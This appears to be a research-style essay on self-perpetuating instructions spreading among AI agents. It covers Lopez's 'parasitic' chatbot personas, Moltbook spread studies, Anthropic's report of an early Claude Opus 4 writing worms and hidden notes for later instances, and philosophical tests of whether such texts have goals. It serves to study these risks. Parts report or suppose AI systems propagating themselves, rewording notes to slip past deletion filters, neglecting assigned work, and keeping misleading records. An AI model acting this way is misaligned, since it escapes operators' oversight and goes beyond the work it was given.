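The name of the made-up cryptocurrency is more like the scribble. A model is very unlikely to invent the same name independently, so an agent with that name in its files almost certainly got it from the text. Language models are also much better than people at copying arbitrary details, because they can have the whole text in their context instead of relying on memory. A verbatim copy made this way meets all three of Sperber's conditions.

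The late messages in the ten-hop runs mixed the original text with material the agents already had. The invitation to join a chain of minds came from the original text, but the agent's description of itself as resourceful and direct came from a file that every clean agent already had. *Replicate after reading*, a reply to Sperber, distinguishes between information that a reader extracts from a text and information that the text merely evokes, and argues that replication is still a useful concept once this distinction is clear. Scott-Phillips describes a similar disagreement among researchers of culture. Both sides accept that people rebuild ideas as they pass them on, but one considers this fundamental to explaining culture, while the other mostly leaves it out of its models.

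Even identical wording can be a coincidence. One Facebook update asked people to copy it and add their place of birth. Many versions were identical because people were born in the same large cities, not because they had copied the birthplace from each other.

The distinction also affects what deleting a text can achieve. If operators deleted every copy of the cryptocurrency text, the coin's name would probably never reappear. But a model writing a new self-perpetuating text would likely fill it with the same talk of protocols and persistence.

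## Have such texts arisen without researchers designing them?

At least one self-perpetuating instruction has circulated on a public network without researchers designing it, and chatbot users have spread many texts that come close to being one. People did much of the writing and copying in these cases. The evidence includes no clear case of one AI reader passing a text to a second, which passed it to a third.

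Nobody controlled these cases or recorded them fully, so researchers have had to work out afterwards who wrote each text, who copied it, and whether any copy produced further copies.

### Seeds and spores

In 2025, some people began to report that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own personality. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes what these users did next. Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites by hand, avoiding AI tools in case they distorted the results. In a later comment, Lopez reported recording 115 cases on Reddit and estimated the total at between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

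Typically, a user introduced the chatbot's persona in forums about AI consciousness, often from an account that had long been dormant. Soon the chatbot was writing most of the user's posts, which kept returning to spirals, recursion and self-awareness. Many users then started a project with the persona, such as a new forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms the user, whether or not its texts get copied, and thinks most of these personas are parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs.

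Two kinds of text from these projects resemble self-perpetuating instructions. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a longer record of one particular persona, meant to restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users posted seeds for strangers to try and mostly kept spores for themselves, though some posted spores widely too.

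Neither kind has to contain an upkeep clause. A seed that only describes a persona gets copied because a person chooses to post it, and by the strict definition it isn't self-perpetuating. It comes closer if the resulting persona writes a new seed and encourages the user to post it. In that case the type of persona lasts, but the wording may change completely from one seed to the next.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced the right kind of persona about half the time. Users in these communities complained that this model was harder to awaken than its predecessor, GPT-4o, so the seeds probably have some effect. But Lopez judged the results informally and didn't compare the seeds with other mystical prompts. A model might respond in the same style to any text about spirals and awakening.

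The few transcripts Lopez found often began with a seed the user had come across, so they document the step from a posted text to a new persona. Lopez also found users and personas producing seeds of their own. The evidence lacks a lineage with both steps, in which a persona from a known seed led to another seed, and that seed led to another persona.

The sample can't be used to estimate a reproduction number either, because Lopez found these people through their posts and so missed anyone whose persona never led to one. One commenter pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. If that is also true of people with such personas, there could be more than a million of them, with very few spreading anything.

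### Why so many personas looked alike

The timing suggests that a change in ChatGPT played a part. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a surge at the start of April. GPT-4o, the model behind the vast majority of cases, had been available since May 2024. OpenAI updated it on 27 March 2025, and on 10 April gave ChatGPT the ability to remember past chats. Lopez mainly suspects the March update, because the surge came before the memory feature. Activity declined in August after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company restored the model within days when users campaigned for it.

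GPT-4o would have been behind most of the ChatGPT cases even if every model were equally prone to them, because it handled about 65% of ChatGPT queries, according to a figure that Lopez cites. But Lopez thinks it was almost the only model that produced these personas when the user hadn't tried to get one. Most other large models could keep a persona going once a user had brought it over.

People may have spread the texts simply because they believed them. In a comment on Lopez's post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that anyone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as a self-replicating text and never mentions what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that the texts that spread best will contain claims to consciousness and rights whether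 or not those claims are true. Nostalgebraist considered this argument itself psychological, because it depends on which claims move people to act.

Both of them could be right. A belief can be a person's reason for copying a text, and the text's wording can still affect how many people adopt that belief. But if a person decides whether to post each copy, the spread of seeds is mainly evidence of what persuades people, not of what AI readers will obey. This applies even when people can't read what they copy. In one exchange that Lopez decoded, two personas wrote to each other in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters. Their users presumably didn't know what the messages contained, but kept passing them on.

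Flattery by the model could also have played a part. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a user who hints at something mystical may get a slightly more mystical answer, which encourages the next hint. The surge began weeks before the release that many people blamed for it, an especially flattering version of ChatGPT from late April 2025. Flattery is also a better explanation for why users kept going than for why strangers ended up with the same spirals and alchemical symbols. A few personas opposed the talk of spirals, and Lopez thinks these were mirroring their users.

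The shared themes may instead have arisen separately, since models can produce similar material without copying one another. Lopez considers this likely in most cases, and mentions users who were upset to find their supposed discoveries in other people's posts. Commenters traced some themes to conversations with earlier models, which GPT-4o could have been trained on. The personas would then share a source without having been copied from one another.

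One commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein already has the potential to misfold. Similarly, a seed might only trigger a persona that the model could already produce.

A small test by Lopez fits this comparison. Some personas wrote in emoji and alchemical symbols, apparently in part as compact spores. Lopez asked several models to translate one such message. Most found loosely similar themes, such as freedom of thought, but the details varied widely, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. A text this vague might prompt a general type of persona, but it is unlikely to restore a particular one.

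Copying would be easier to detect with ordinary spores, because each contains the details of one persona. If strangers' chatbots took on the same name and history after a spore appeared online, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. One commenter reported that a short text restored the same persona in models from several companies, though models that reason before answering soon returned to their usual manner. This is one person's account, and it describes a persona that persisted with a person's help rather than one that spread.

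### A search for spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, provides a more direct test. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw and by default read the site every four hours or more and decide whether to post. A text on Moltbook could therefore pass from agent to agent without a person pasting it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before 19 March 2026. They first removed about half of the posts because they mentioned mbc-20, a token that was the subject of a long spam campaign. They then filtered the remaining 700,000 for key phrases, such as requests to repost something or to change a startup file, which left about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, written by only about 400 authors, as real attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

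To find out whether other agents had passed these texts on, the researchers looked for posts with the same links or unusual names, posts that shared a run of ten words, and posts with a similar meaning. All three searches turned up essentially the same groups of posts. One agent or a handful had written most of the posts in each group, though the groups had at first looked like successful spread. In nearly every case, the posts stopped soon after those agents did.

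The most prominent attempt advertised m/askmoltys, a forum on the site. The text had a complete upkeep clause, which instructed agents to post in the forum, attach the whole invitation to all future posts, and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts wrote the great majority of the posts. They posted at the same regular rate and probably belonged to one person. Some other agents followed the instructions, but activity in the forum declined quickly once the seven accounts stopped. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the text spread by one hop at most.

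The timing shows that the text couldn't sustain its own spread, but some agents may still have picked it up from agents other than the original seven accounts. Suppose the seven accounts wrote 100 posts, and every post, whoever wrote it, led to an average of 0.2 new ones. The 100 posts would lead to 20 by other agents, those 20 to four more, and those four to about one. A few agents would have picked up the text second-hand, yet posting would still end almost as soon as the seven accounts went quiet. To rule out second-hand spread, researchers would need to know which posts each agent had read.

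The m/askmoltys text is the clearest example of a self-perpetuating instruction from outside research, but somebody evidently designed it, so it didn't arise by accident. Its designer may not have needed the upkeep clause. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts may be easier than persuading agents to copy a text.

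The search found one partial exception, Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and shedding shells. One agent wrote most of these posts too, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. The posts encouraged agents to take the message to other networks and to install a program that replaced their startup and memory files with the religion's texts. The program would do some of the copying, as the altered installation script did in the researchers' imitation of Moltbook. This route doesn't seem to have worked well, since fewer than ten of the posts with the installation instruction came from other agents, and the replacement files didn't appear to be designed to spread further.

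Crustafarianism was also popular with people. Some owners probably read about it, and if they then told their agents to join in, the agents' posts would look as though one agent had persuaded another.

A search of public posts can also miss real spread. It doesn't cover texts that agents saved in their files without posting or passed on through other channels. The key phrases favour explicit requests. The researchers also removed the mbc-20 posts as spam, so they didn't check whether any agents had copied those of their own accord. Still, a text spreading fast through other public posts should have left a large group of posts by many different authors, and the search found no such group.

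### How much of Moltbook was people?

A post on Moltbook might come from an agent acting alone, an agent following its owner's request, or a person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to distinguish agents from people by the timing of their posts. It cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a news investigation that found people could post as any agent.

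An agent left to its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner may ask for a post at any time. For each author, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the average time between an author's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Li counted authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts over 14 days, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

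Li then found the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. None of these posts came from an author in the autonomous group. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a 44-hour shutdown, which followed a security breach and reset every agent's login. If a theme became much rarer afterwards, this would suggest that people had been keeping it going.

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown |
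|---|---|---|
| Hostility to people | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

These falls are weak evidence of human influence. The phrase "my human", which had the second-largest fall, came from the site's own instructions to agents, and Li attributes its decline to an interruption in those instructions. The same interruption, or a loss of novelty, could have affected the other themes.

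On average, 91% of the material on these themes appeared in new posts and 9% in replies. Li takes this as a sign that people were broadcasting the themes and that agents weren't spreading them in conversation. But the m/askmoltys text instructed agents to write new posts, so copying from agent to agent could produce the same pattern.

The timing measure has a problem too. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, except during the shutdown, would have a CoV of about 1.02 and count as human-influenced, unless Li's calculation leaves out the 44-hour gap. Agents that joined after the shutdown wouldn't be affected.

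Li checked the measure against the content of the posts and the characteristics of the owners' accounts, but neither was related to timing. This leaves the shutdown as the main check, and Li describes it in two contradictory ways. In one version, human-influenced authors returned first, and authors with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours. In the other, agents on a schedule returned first because they didn't need reconnecting, and autonomous authors made up 47.9% of those active from 3 to 6 February. Both percentages may be correct, since they cover different periods.

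Regular timing wouldn't prove that an agent was acting independently, because a person can write a program that posts on a schedule. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li also cites an earlier analysis that found about a third of all messages on the site were duplicates of popular templates. With so much automated posting, repeated text on Moltbook is poor evidence that agents persuaded one another.

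Li traces Crustafarianism to a post on 29 January and considers its absurd humour a sign of human writing. A language model could easily have written it, though, with or without a request from its owner. Li's evidence makes it very plausible that humans played a large role on Moltbook, but it can't establish who wrote a particular text.

Agents on Moltbook may also have been hard to influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, by Li, Li and Zhou (2026), found that the agents stuck to their own habits and hardly adapted to the others they interacted with. If so, getting them to pass on a text would have been hard even if many of them read it.

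### Notes that models wrote for later instances

It is much clearer who wrote a text when individual models are tested. Anthropic's May 2025 report on testing Claude Opus 4 described an early version that sometimes tried to write self-propagating worms and left hidden notes for later instances, though these efforts would probably have failed in practice. The test prompts encouraged that kind of reasoning, so the finding is better evidence that the model could have the idea than that it would often act on it in ordinary use.

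Leaving a note also completes only part of the cycle, because a later instance would still have to copy it. The note might not include an instruction to do so, and might only contain a plan or a warning for that instance.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned message board within hours of its first message, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Messages on a board can attract new readers in this way without anyone copying them, because every new arrival can read the originals.

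## When does a text that gets itself copied have a goal?

On most accounts of goals, a self-perpetuating instruction has no goal by itself, but the instruction and a model that follows it can together have one. A lineage of copies is harder to classify, because selection can make its texts better at getting copied even if no model aims at that. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about similar cases, such as genes and thermostats, and several of their tests for goals also work for texts.

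The longer of the two file-conversion notes, which lists three finished files and includes an upkeep clause, is enough to compare the three candidates. The single text is one copy of that note in one file, with fixed wording. The lineage is the note and all copies descended from it, including reworded ones. The text with its reader is an instance that has the note in its context and acts on it.

### What the note is for

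According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined the word "meme", introduced the distinction between replicators and vehicles in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene, and a vehicle is something that carries replicators, such as an organism. The study-guide publisher SuperSummary lists longevity, fecundity (how many copies it leaves) and fidelity (how accurate the copies are) as the qualities that help a replicator survive.

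These qualities belong mainly to the lineage. A gene lasts as long as copies of it exist, even if any one molecule is lost, and so does the note. If fifty workspaces each have a copy, an operator who deletes one copy hardly affects the lineage. The model that reads the note resembles a vehicle, since it carries the note from one workspace to the next, but the model isn't copied in the process.

A replicator needn't have a goal. Programmers copy the MIT licence very widely, but it only states a condition that they choose to meet, which is that copies of the software include the licence. Dawkins's three qualities of a successful replicator (longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity) help to predict which texts will become common, but they don't distinguish a text with a goal from one that merely gets copied.

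The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) explains purpose in terms of why a thing exists. Roughly, a thing can get a function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and exist partly because they had it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes for hearts. A thing may also have what Millikan calls a derived function, which it gets when its maker has a function that it normally carries out by making things of that kind.

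When an instance first writes the longer note, no earlier copies exist, so any function the note has comes from that instance. By the tenth round of copying, the note also has a function that comes from its history. It exists because the upkeep clause in earlier copies led instances to copy it, so the clause now has the function of getting the note copied. This would be true even if the first instance had included the clause by mistake.

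The same words can therefore have different functions. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person, formed by chance when scattered molecules come together. The double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart has the wrong history. Many people find this hard to accept, but Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks people use to recognise gold but isn't gold. If a model happened to write the longer note word for word without having seen it, its text would likewise lack the function that the lineage had acquired. An investigator can't tell from the wording alone whether a text has this function, and has to find out where the text came from.

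A thing can also have a function that it never performs. Millikan's examples include a can opener that won't open cans and a mating display that fails to attract a mate. By this standard, a copy of the note in an archive folder that no instance opens still has the function of getting copied. Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushme pullyu Representations* that a type of thing often needs to work in only a small proportion of cases to spread, so most copies can fail without ending the lineage. If only one reader in 20 obeyed the note, but that reader copied it into 30 workspaces, each reading would produce 1.5 new copies on average.

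Millikan applies the same idea to language in *The Language* (2014), arguing that a word or phrase stays in use because it serves the purposes of both speakers and hearers often enough. If hearers gained nothing from responding to it in the usual way, they would stop, and the phrase would fall out of use. This check is weaker for language models. A person who has wasted an afternoon on a chain letter may throw away the next one, but when an instance wastes a session on the note, the model's weights don't change, so the next instance is just as likely to comply. The note could keep working until developers retrained or replaced the model.

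Having a function is not the same as having a goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Samir Okasha observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Goals belong to things that behave or to processes that unfold, and antlers do neither, just like a note in a file.

### When it helps to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett focuses on whether assuming a goal helps to predict what a thing will do. An observer who treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's view that the stance succeeds or fails on practical grounds, whether or not the thing "really" has beliefs.

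Assuming a goal helps a lot in predicting what a text and its reader will do together. If someone makes the workspace read-only, an observer who assumes that the agent is trying to preserve the note can predict that the agent will look for another place to save it, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Assuming that the note alone is trying to survive adds nothing, because an observer can already predict that the file will stay where it is until someone moves or deletes it.

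Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and examining its physiology may not reveal anything these behaviours share. Only the goal of getting food unites them. An agent could meet this condition by running a copy command in one workspace, typing the note into a message in another, and adding a line to a startup file in a third. A backup program that copied the note every night would not meet it, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything the program does.

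Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that a concept which unites an animal's behaviour for one theorist may be mere shorthand for a list of reflexes to another. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan detours around obstacles to reach their prey, but experiments showed that they were following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Similarly, an agent might seem devoted to the note when it only copies every instruction file into each new workspace out of habit. To check, an observer could add other instruction files and see whether the agent takes more trouble over the note than over the others.

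Dennett also argues that there can be reasons no mind represents, and this idea applies to the lineage. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is to remove competitors for its adoptive parents' attention, though the chick surely doesn't know this. Dennett compares such reasons to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before any physicist calculated one. The changes that made some strains of text spread better in *Mind Viruses* can have reasons of this kind. If copies with a softened order persuade more readers, that explains why the softened order becomes common, even if the instance that softened it did so only to be polite.

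This gives an observer limited help in predicting what a lineage will do. As Dennett says, selection can only filter. It can preserve a helpful change, but it can't ensure that one appears. Dennett considers this a difference of degree between selection and human engineers, since some engineers also adopt whatever design happens to occur to them. A lineage of texts may be closer to a good engineer than a biological lineage is. In standard evolutionary theory, mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, but a model that rewords the note may predict what would persuade the next reader. The foresight then belongs to the model doing the rewording, though, and the lineage only benefits from it.

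Okasha adds that to treat something as an agent with a goal, an observer has to find unity of purpose in it, meaning that its goals fit together and its actions tend to further them. Even a predictable system can lack this unity. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* partly lacks it. The ant looks for food like any other, but every evening it climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat it, which the parasite needs to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served its own survival would misunderstand it.

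An agent that carries the longer note can be divided in much the same way. While there are files left to convert, preserving the note and doing the work don't conflict much. Later, the agent spends time copying an outdated record into workspaces where it has other things to do. In *Mind Viruses*, some Gemini agents neglected their work for the text, while other agents did the reverse. An agent whose startup file contains only the text is less divided, because it has no other work to interfere.

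The lineage has less unity than either. Its reworded copies compete for the same files and readers, so a change that helps one copy may displace another. In this respect, the lineage looks more like a group than an organism. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) treats organisms as the main examples of biological agents because they show unity of purpose more readily than genes or groups do, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

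### Correcting course and changing course

A homing torpedo shows two common signs of goal-directed behaviour, which Babcock and McShea (2021) call persistence and plasticity in *An externalist teleology*. Persistence means that it turns back towards the target ship if a current drags it off course, and plasticity means that it can find the ship from many different starting points. Babcock and McShea argue that a larger structure, or field, surrounds and guides a goal-directed system. For the torpedo, this is the sound field around the ship. The torpedo's electronics are essential, but they contain no information about where the ship is.

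The single text shows neither sign, since a note that someone moves to an archive folder will stay there. The lineage seems to show both. If an operator cleans one agent, its neighbours can pass the text back, and the text can become common no matter which agent carried it first. But this ability to recover is weak evidence that the lineage has a goal, because a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, and hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. According to Okasha, no purely behavioural definition has both excluded the marble and identified what each real goal is.

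The signs of a goal are clearer when the text is considered together with its reader. An agent that finds the note missing from one workspace can restore it from any other, and can return to the job after an hour's distraction. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that goal-directed behaviour arises between complete freedom and complete control. The backup program has too little freedom to qualify, while an agent that ignores the note after reading it has too much.

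It is less clear whether the note guides the agent or is only part of its machinery. Babcock and McShea consider an organism in which a gene switches the response to light from moving towards it to moving away. They hold that the light still guides the organism. On this comparison, the note is like the gene, because it makes the agent respond to missing copies, and the list of workspaces is like the light, because it shows the agent where to go. The note is also small, while a field has to be larger than what it guides.

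But Babcock and McShea also treat a person's intentions as a field around their thoughts. Someone who intends to buy bread may start thinking about car keys or take a phone call, and the intention brings them back to the bread. A startup file that loads at every session could similarly bring an agent back to its task after it has moved on to another project. On either comparison, their account fits the text and its reader taken together, but it doesn't settle how much of the guidance comes from the text.

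Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a more precise test. Agents, they say, are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

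0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time. The chances for left and right then swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Suppose a company installs a filter that deletes any file containing a request to copy it. The note's upkeep clause used to lead to more copies, and now it leads to fewer. The single text fails the test for the same reason as the rock. Its wording is fixed, so it still contains the request even though the request now gets it deleted.

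The lineage can get past the filter, but only slowly and with some luck. Suppose it has 100 copies, each with a 1% chance of a rewording that gets past. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case the lineage dies out. If exactly one copy gets past, and the number of such copies doubles with each generation, the lineage needs seven generations to recover its former size. No copy has changed its behaviour in response to the filter. The filter has removed the other 99 copies, and the descendants of the one that got past have replaced them.

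A capable AI instance that reads about the filter can reword the request, or save the note somewhere the filter doesn't cover, before any copy is lost. To do this, it has to know about the filter, have a way to get around it and still be willing to follow the note. Kenton and colleagues include a similar requirement, since their mouse changes direction only if it is aware that the cheese has moved.

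Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, would fail the test after training because their behaviour no longer adapts. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but it could still pass because the test is about behaviour, and a model can behave differently when its context contains different information. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences, and it is just as easy to tell a language model this.

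The note's lineage has a closer parallel in Kenton and colleagues' discussion of thermostats. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would keep working as before and make a cold room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The note's creation process is the repeated copying, rewording and deletion that determine which versions exist.

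*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this method because the result can depend on how the observer describes the system. The method uses extra variables to represent how each part of a system behaves, but has no rule for when to include them. It finds an agent only when they are included, even though the system is essentially the same either way. The lineage raises the same problem, because an observer can describe it as one thing whose wording adapts to the filter, or as many unchanging texts, most of which the filter deletes. Both descriptions fit the facts, but only the first makes the lineage look like an agent. The text together with its reader is less open to this problem, because a single instance changes its behaviour.

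The table gives the results of all six tests for the longer note.

| Test | Single text | Lineage | Text with its reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins: is it a replicator? | Only as one copy among many | Yes, if the copying is accurate enough | No, the reader is more like a vehicle |
| Dennett: does assuming a goal help prediction? | No | A little, mostly in hindsight | Yes |
| Millikan: does it have the function of getting copied? | Yes, from its author at first and later also from its history | Yes, in the upkeep clause of its later copies | Only the text does |
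| Okasha: does it have unity of purpose? | No, a file doesn't act | Little, because copies compete | Yes, unless the note conflicts with other work |
| McShea: does it show persistence and plasticity? | No | Yes, but perhaps only as a marble does | Yes |
| Kenton: would it act differently if the effects changed? | No | Slowly, through selection | At once, if the reader knows and complies |

Together, the text and the model reading it do best on the behavioural tests for having a goal, but their function of getting copied comes entirely from the text. The behaviour, and with it the goal, may therefore come entirely from the model.

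### Does the model do all the work?

The model reads the note, works out what it means, finds the workspaces and writes the copies. The note does none of this itself. A shopping list doesn't want bread, even if the person holding it does. By the same reasoning, any goal here belongs to the model, and the text only prompts it, as a user's request would.

The objection is right about the single text, which doesn't have a goal by any of the behavioural tests. But the model's abilities can't explain why it uses them to copy this note. Two instances of the same model have the same weights and skills, but if only one has the note in its context, only that one will look for workspaces to copy it into, because of the text. When two models read the same note and only one complies, the difference lies in the models. The copying depends on the text and the model together, so neither explains it alone.

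Defenders of the text can also point to genes, which don't copy themselves either but are copied by the machinery of the cell. *Exploding the genome miracle* (McGill Reporter, 2000) covers a lecture in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin said that genes are not self-renewing, whatever people claim. Biologists still say that genes have functions, and many follow Dawkins in describing evolution from the gene's point of view. If depending on outside machinery disqualified the note, it would disqualify genes as well.

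But genes and cells share a history, unlike the note and its reader. A cell's copying machinery exists because earlier genes that helped build such machinery left more copies. *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994) describes bodies as products of a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. Okasha adds that organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes, so the genes mostly work towards the same result.

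Nothing comparable ties the note to the model. Developers trained the model for other purposes, the note played no part in that training, and they can train the next model to resist such notes. A model can also refuse, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did even when the text was in its startup file. A cell has no general ability to judge what a gene is for and decline to copy it.

The liver fluke is a better comparison for such a text than a gene in its own cell. The fluke also depends on a body it did not build, and the ant it infects gains nothing. But flukes have had a very long time to evolve ways of controlling ants, while a new text must rely on the habits its reader acquired in training. Breeding texts on a particular model, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did, reduces this disadvantage for that model but may do little for others.

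The argument from genes therefore shows that a thing can have a function even though something else copies it, which Millikan's account already allowed. It doesn't show that the thing has a goal. Even in biology, Okasha assigns functions to an organism's parts and goals to the whole organism, which is what acts.

Okasha's discussion of how goals work inside a system suggests a better way to separate the note's role from the model's. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by having an inner state that represents the goal, comparing that state with its actual situation, and changing the situation to match. The longer note supplies the representation, since it describes a condition in which every workspace has a copy, and the model makes the comparison and acts. Copying requires both, so it is reasonable to assign the goal to the note and the model together while the note is in the context.

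Even if all this is true, the model's real goal may often be to do what its user wants, with copying only a means to that end. Kenton and colleagues' method includes a way to check. The mouse adjusts to how slippery the ice is only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affected that, the mouse would stop adjusting, which shows that it values the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means.

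For the note, the equivalent is to break the link between copying and the user's wishes. The user could tell the agent that all five files are finished and that new workspaces should start empty. An agent that copied the note only to be helpful would stop. If it kept copying, and found new ways to do so when the user blocked the old ones, then copying would have become an end in itself for that instance. The Gemini agents that gave up programming to protect a text may look like an example of this, but their behaviour isn't enough to tell, because they may have believed they were following legitimate instructions.

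### What the author wanted and what selection rewards

An instance that writes the longer note presumably wants its successor to finish converting the files. It adds the upkeep clause so that the record doesn't get lost. For the author, copying is a means to getting the work done. But the lineage continues as long as the note is copied, even if no one converts another file.

The author's goal and the spread of the note coincide until the last file is finished. Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to changes in the light, so the goal of their behaviour seems to be a constant level of light. But the behaviour probably evolved because of something that varies with the light, such as the risk from predators. As long as light and danger change together, the difference doesn't affect the plankton.

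After that, selection preserves the payload only if the payload affects copying. Suppose each carrier meets five clean readers. The full note persuades half of them, which gives 2.5 new copies, while a version without the payload persuades 60%, which gives 3. The ratio of shorter to full copies then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. If the shorter version starts as one copy in a hundred, it becomes the more common one after 26 generations. If the payload had made the note more persuasive, the shorter version would have become rarer.

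A payload that survives because it persuades readers needn't be true or useful. Suppose an AI leaves its successors a note recording how many of five files are done. A successor that tidies up will delete a copy that says all five are done, but it is more likely to keep one that says only three are, because the work looks unfinished. Over time, most of the surviving copies could list work as unfinished that was completed long ago. Selection would favour these outdated copies even though the note's author wanted an accurate record.

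Authors can keep the payload in place by making copying depend on it, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did when they bred texts for both spread and belief. Otherwise, a payload may have only the function its author gave it. For example, AgentWorm's instruction to collect information about a computer served the attacker, but this didn't help persuade the next agent. In Millikan's terms, the instruction had a derived function but no function from the history of its copies. That would change if an attacker re-released whichever versions had gathered the most information.

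While the instance that wrote the note is still running, it can rewrite the note when circumstances change, so the note and its author together pass Kenton and colleagues' test, just as the thermostat and its designers do. Once that instance is gone, only later readers can adapt the note. A reader who understands the author's purpose can keep adapting the note to serve it, but one who follows only the upkeep clause will preserve the words even after they stop serving that purpose.

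Saying that selection has a goal of its own is only a figure of speech. Selection has no foresight, so a change that produces more copies now can leave the lineage worse off later. Dennett mentions a parasite that castrates the snails it lives in. If the snails don't evolve a defence, the parasites may wipe out their hosts and go extinct themselves. A strain of the note could likewise outcompete every milder strain and then die out because it took up so much of each agent's time that the owners shut the agents down.

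## Could an agenda written in text outlast the models that read it?

A text can easily outlast the models that read it, because files remain when a company switches to a new model. An agenda, meaning a plan that successive instances and then successive models maintain in files and carry out, is harder to sustain. Each new model has to find the plan, understand it and go along with it, and a model that refuses threatens the plan more than the loss of copies does.

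The case is hypothetical, but the note about the five files could grow into a plan to convert every document a company owns, with an upkeep clause requiring each instance to preserve the plan and pass it on. The work could take years, and the company would probably change its model several times in that period.

### What the plan would need

Storage is the easiest requirement to meet, since a plan of a few pages fits in any file. But a copy is only useful where a later instance will come across it, and a company can accidentally make intact text hard to find. Many retrieval stores use an embedding model, which turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and lists from different embedding models aren't comparable. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, switched a store to a newer embedding model. Converting every entry made the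 agents' answers 11.90 percentage points more accurate, while converting half gained only 4.96 points. The software kept running either way, so an operator might not notice that a plan in the unconverted half had become harder to find.

The plan also needs readers, and someone has to pay for their computation. If the company's own agents read it, the company is already paying. An agent without an owner has to find the money itself.

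Those readers must then both convert documents and follow the upkeep clause. An instance that preserves the plan but converts nothing keeps the text going without advancing its agenda. If an instance converts documents but ignores the upkeep clause, the plan may end with that instance.

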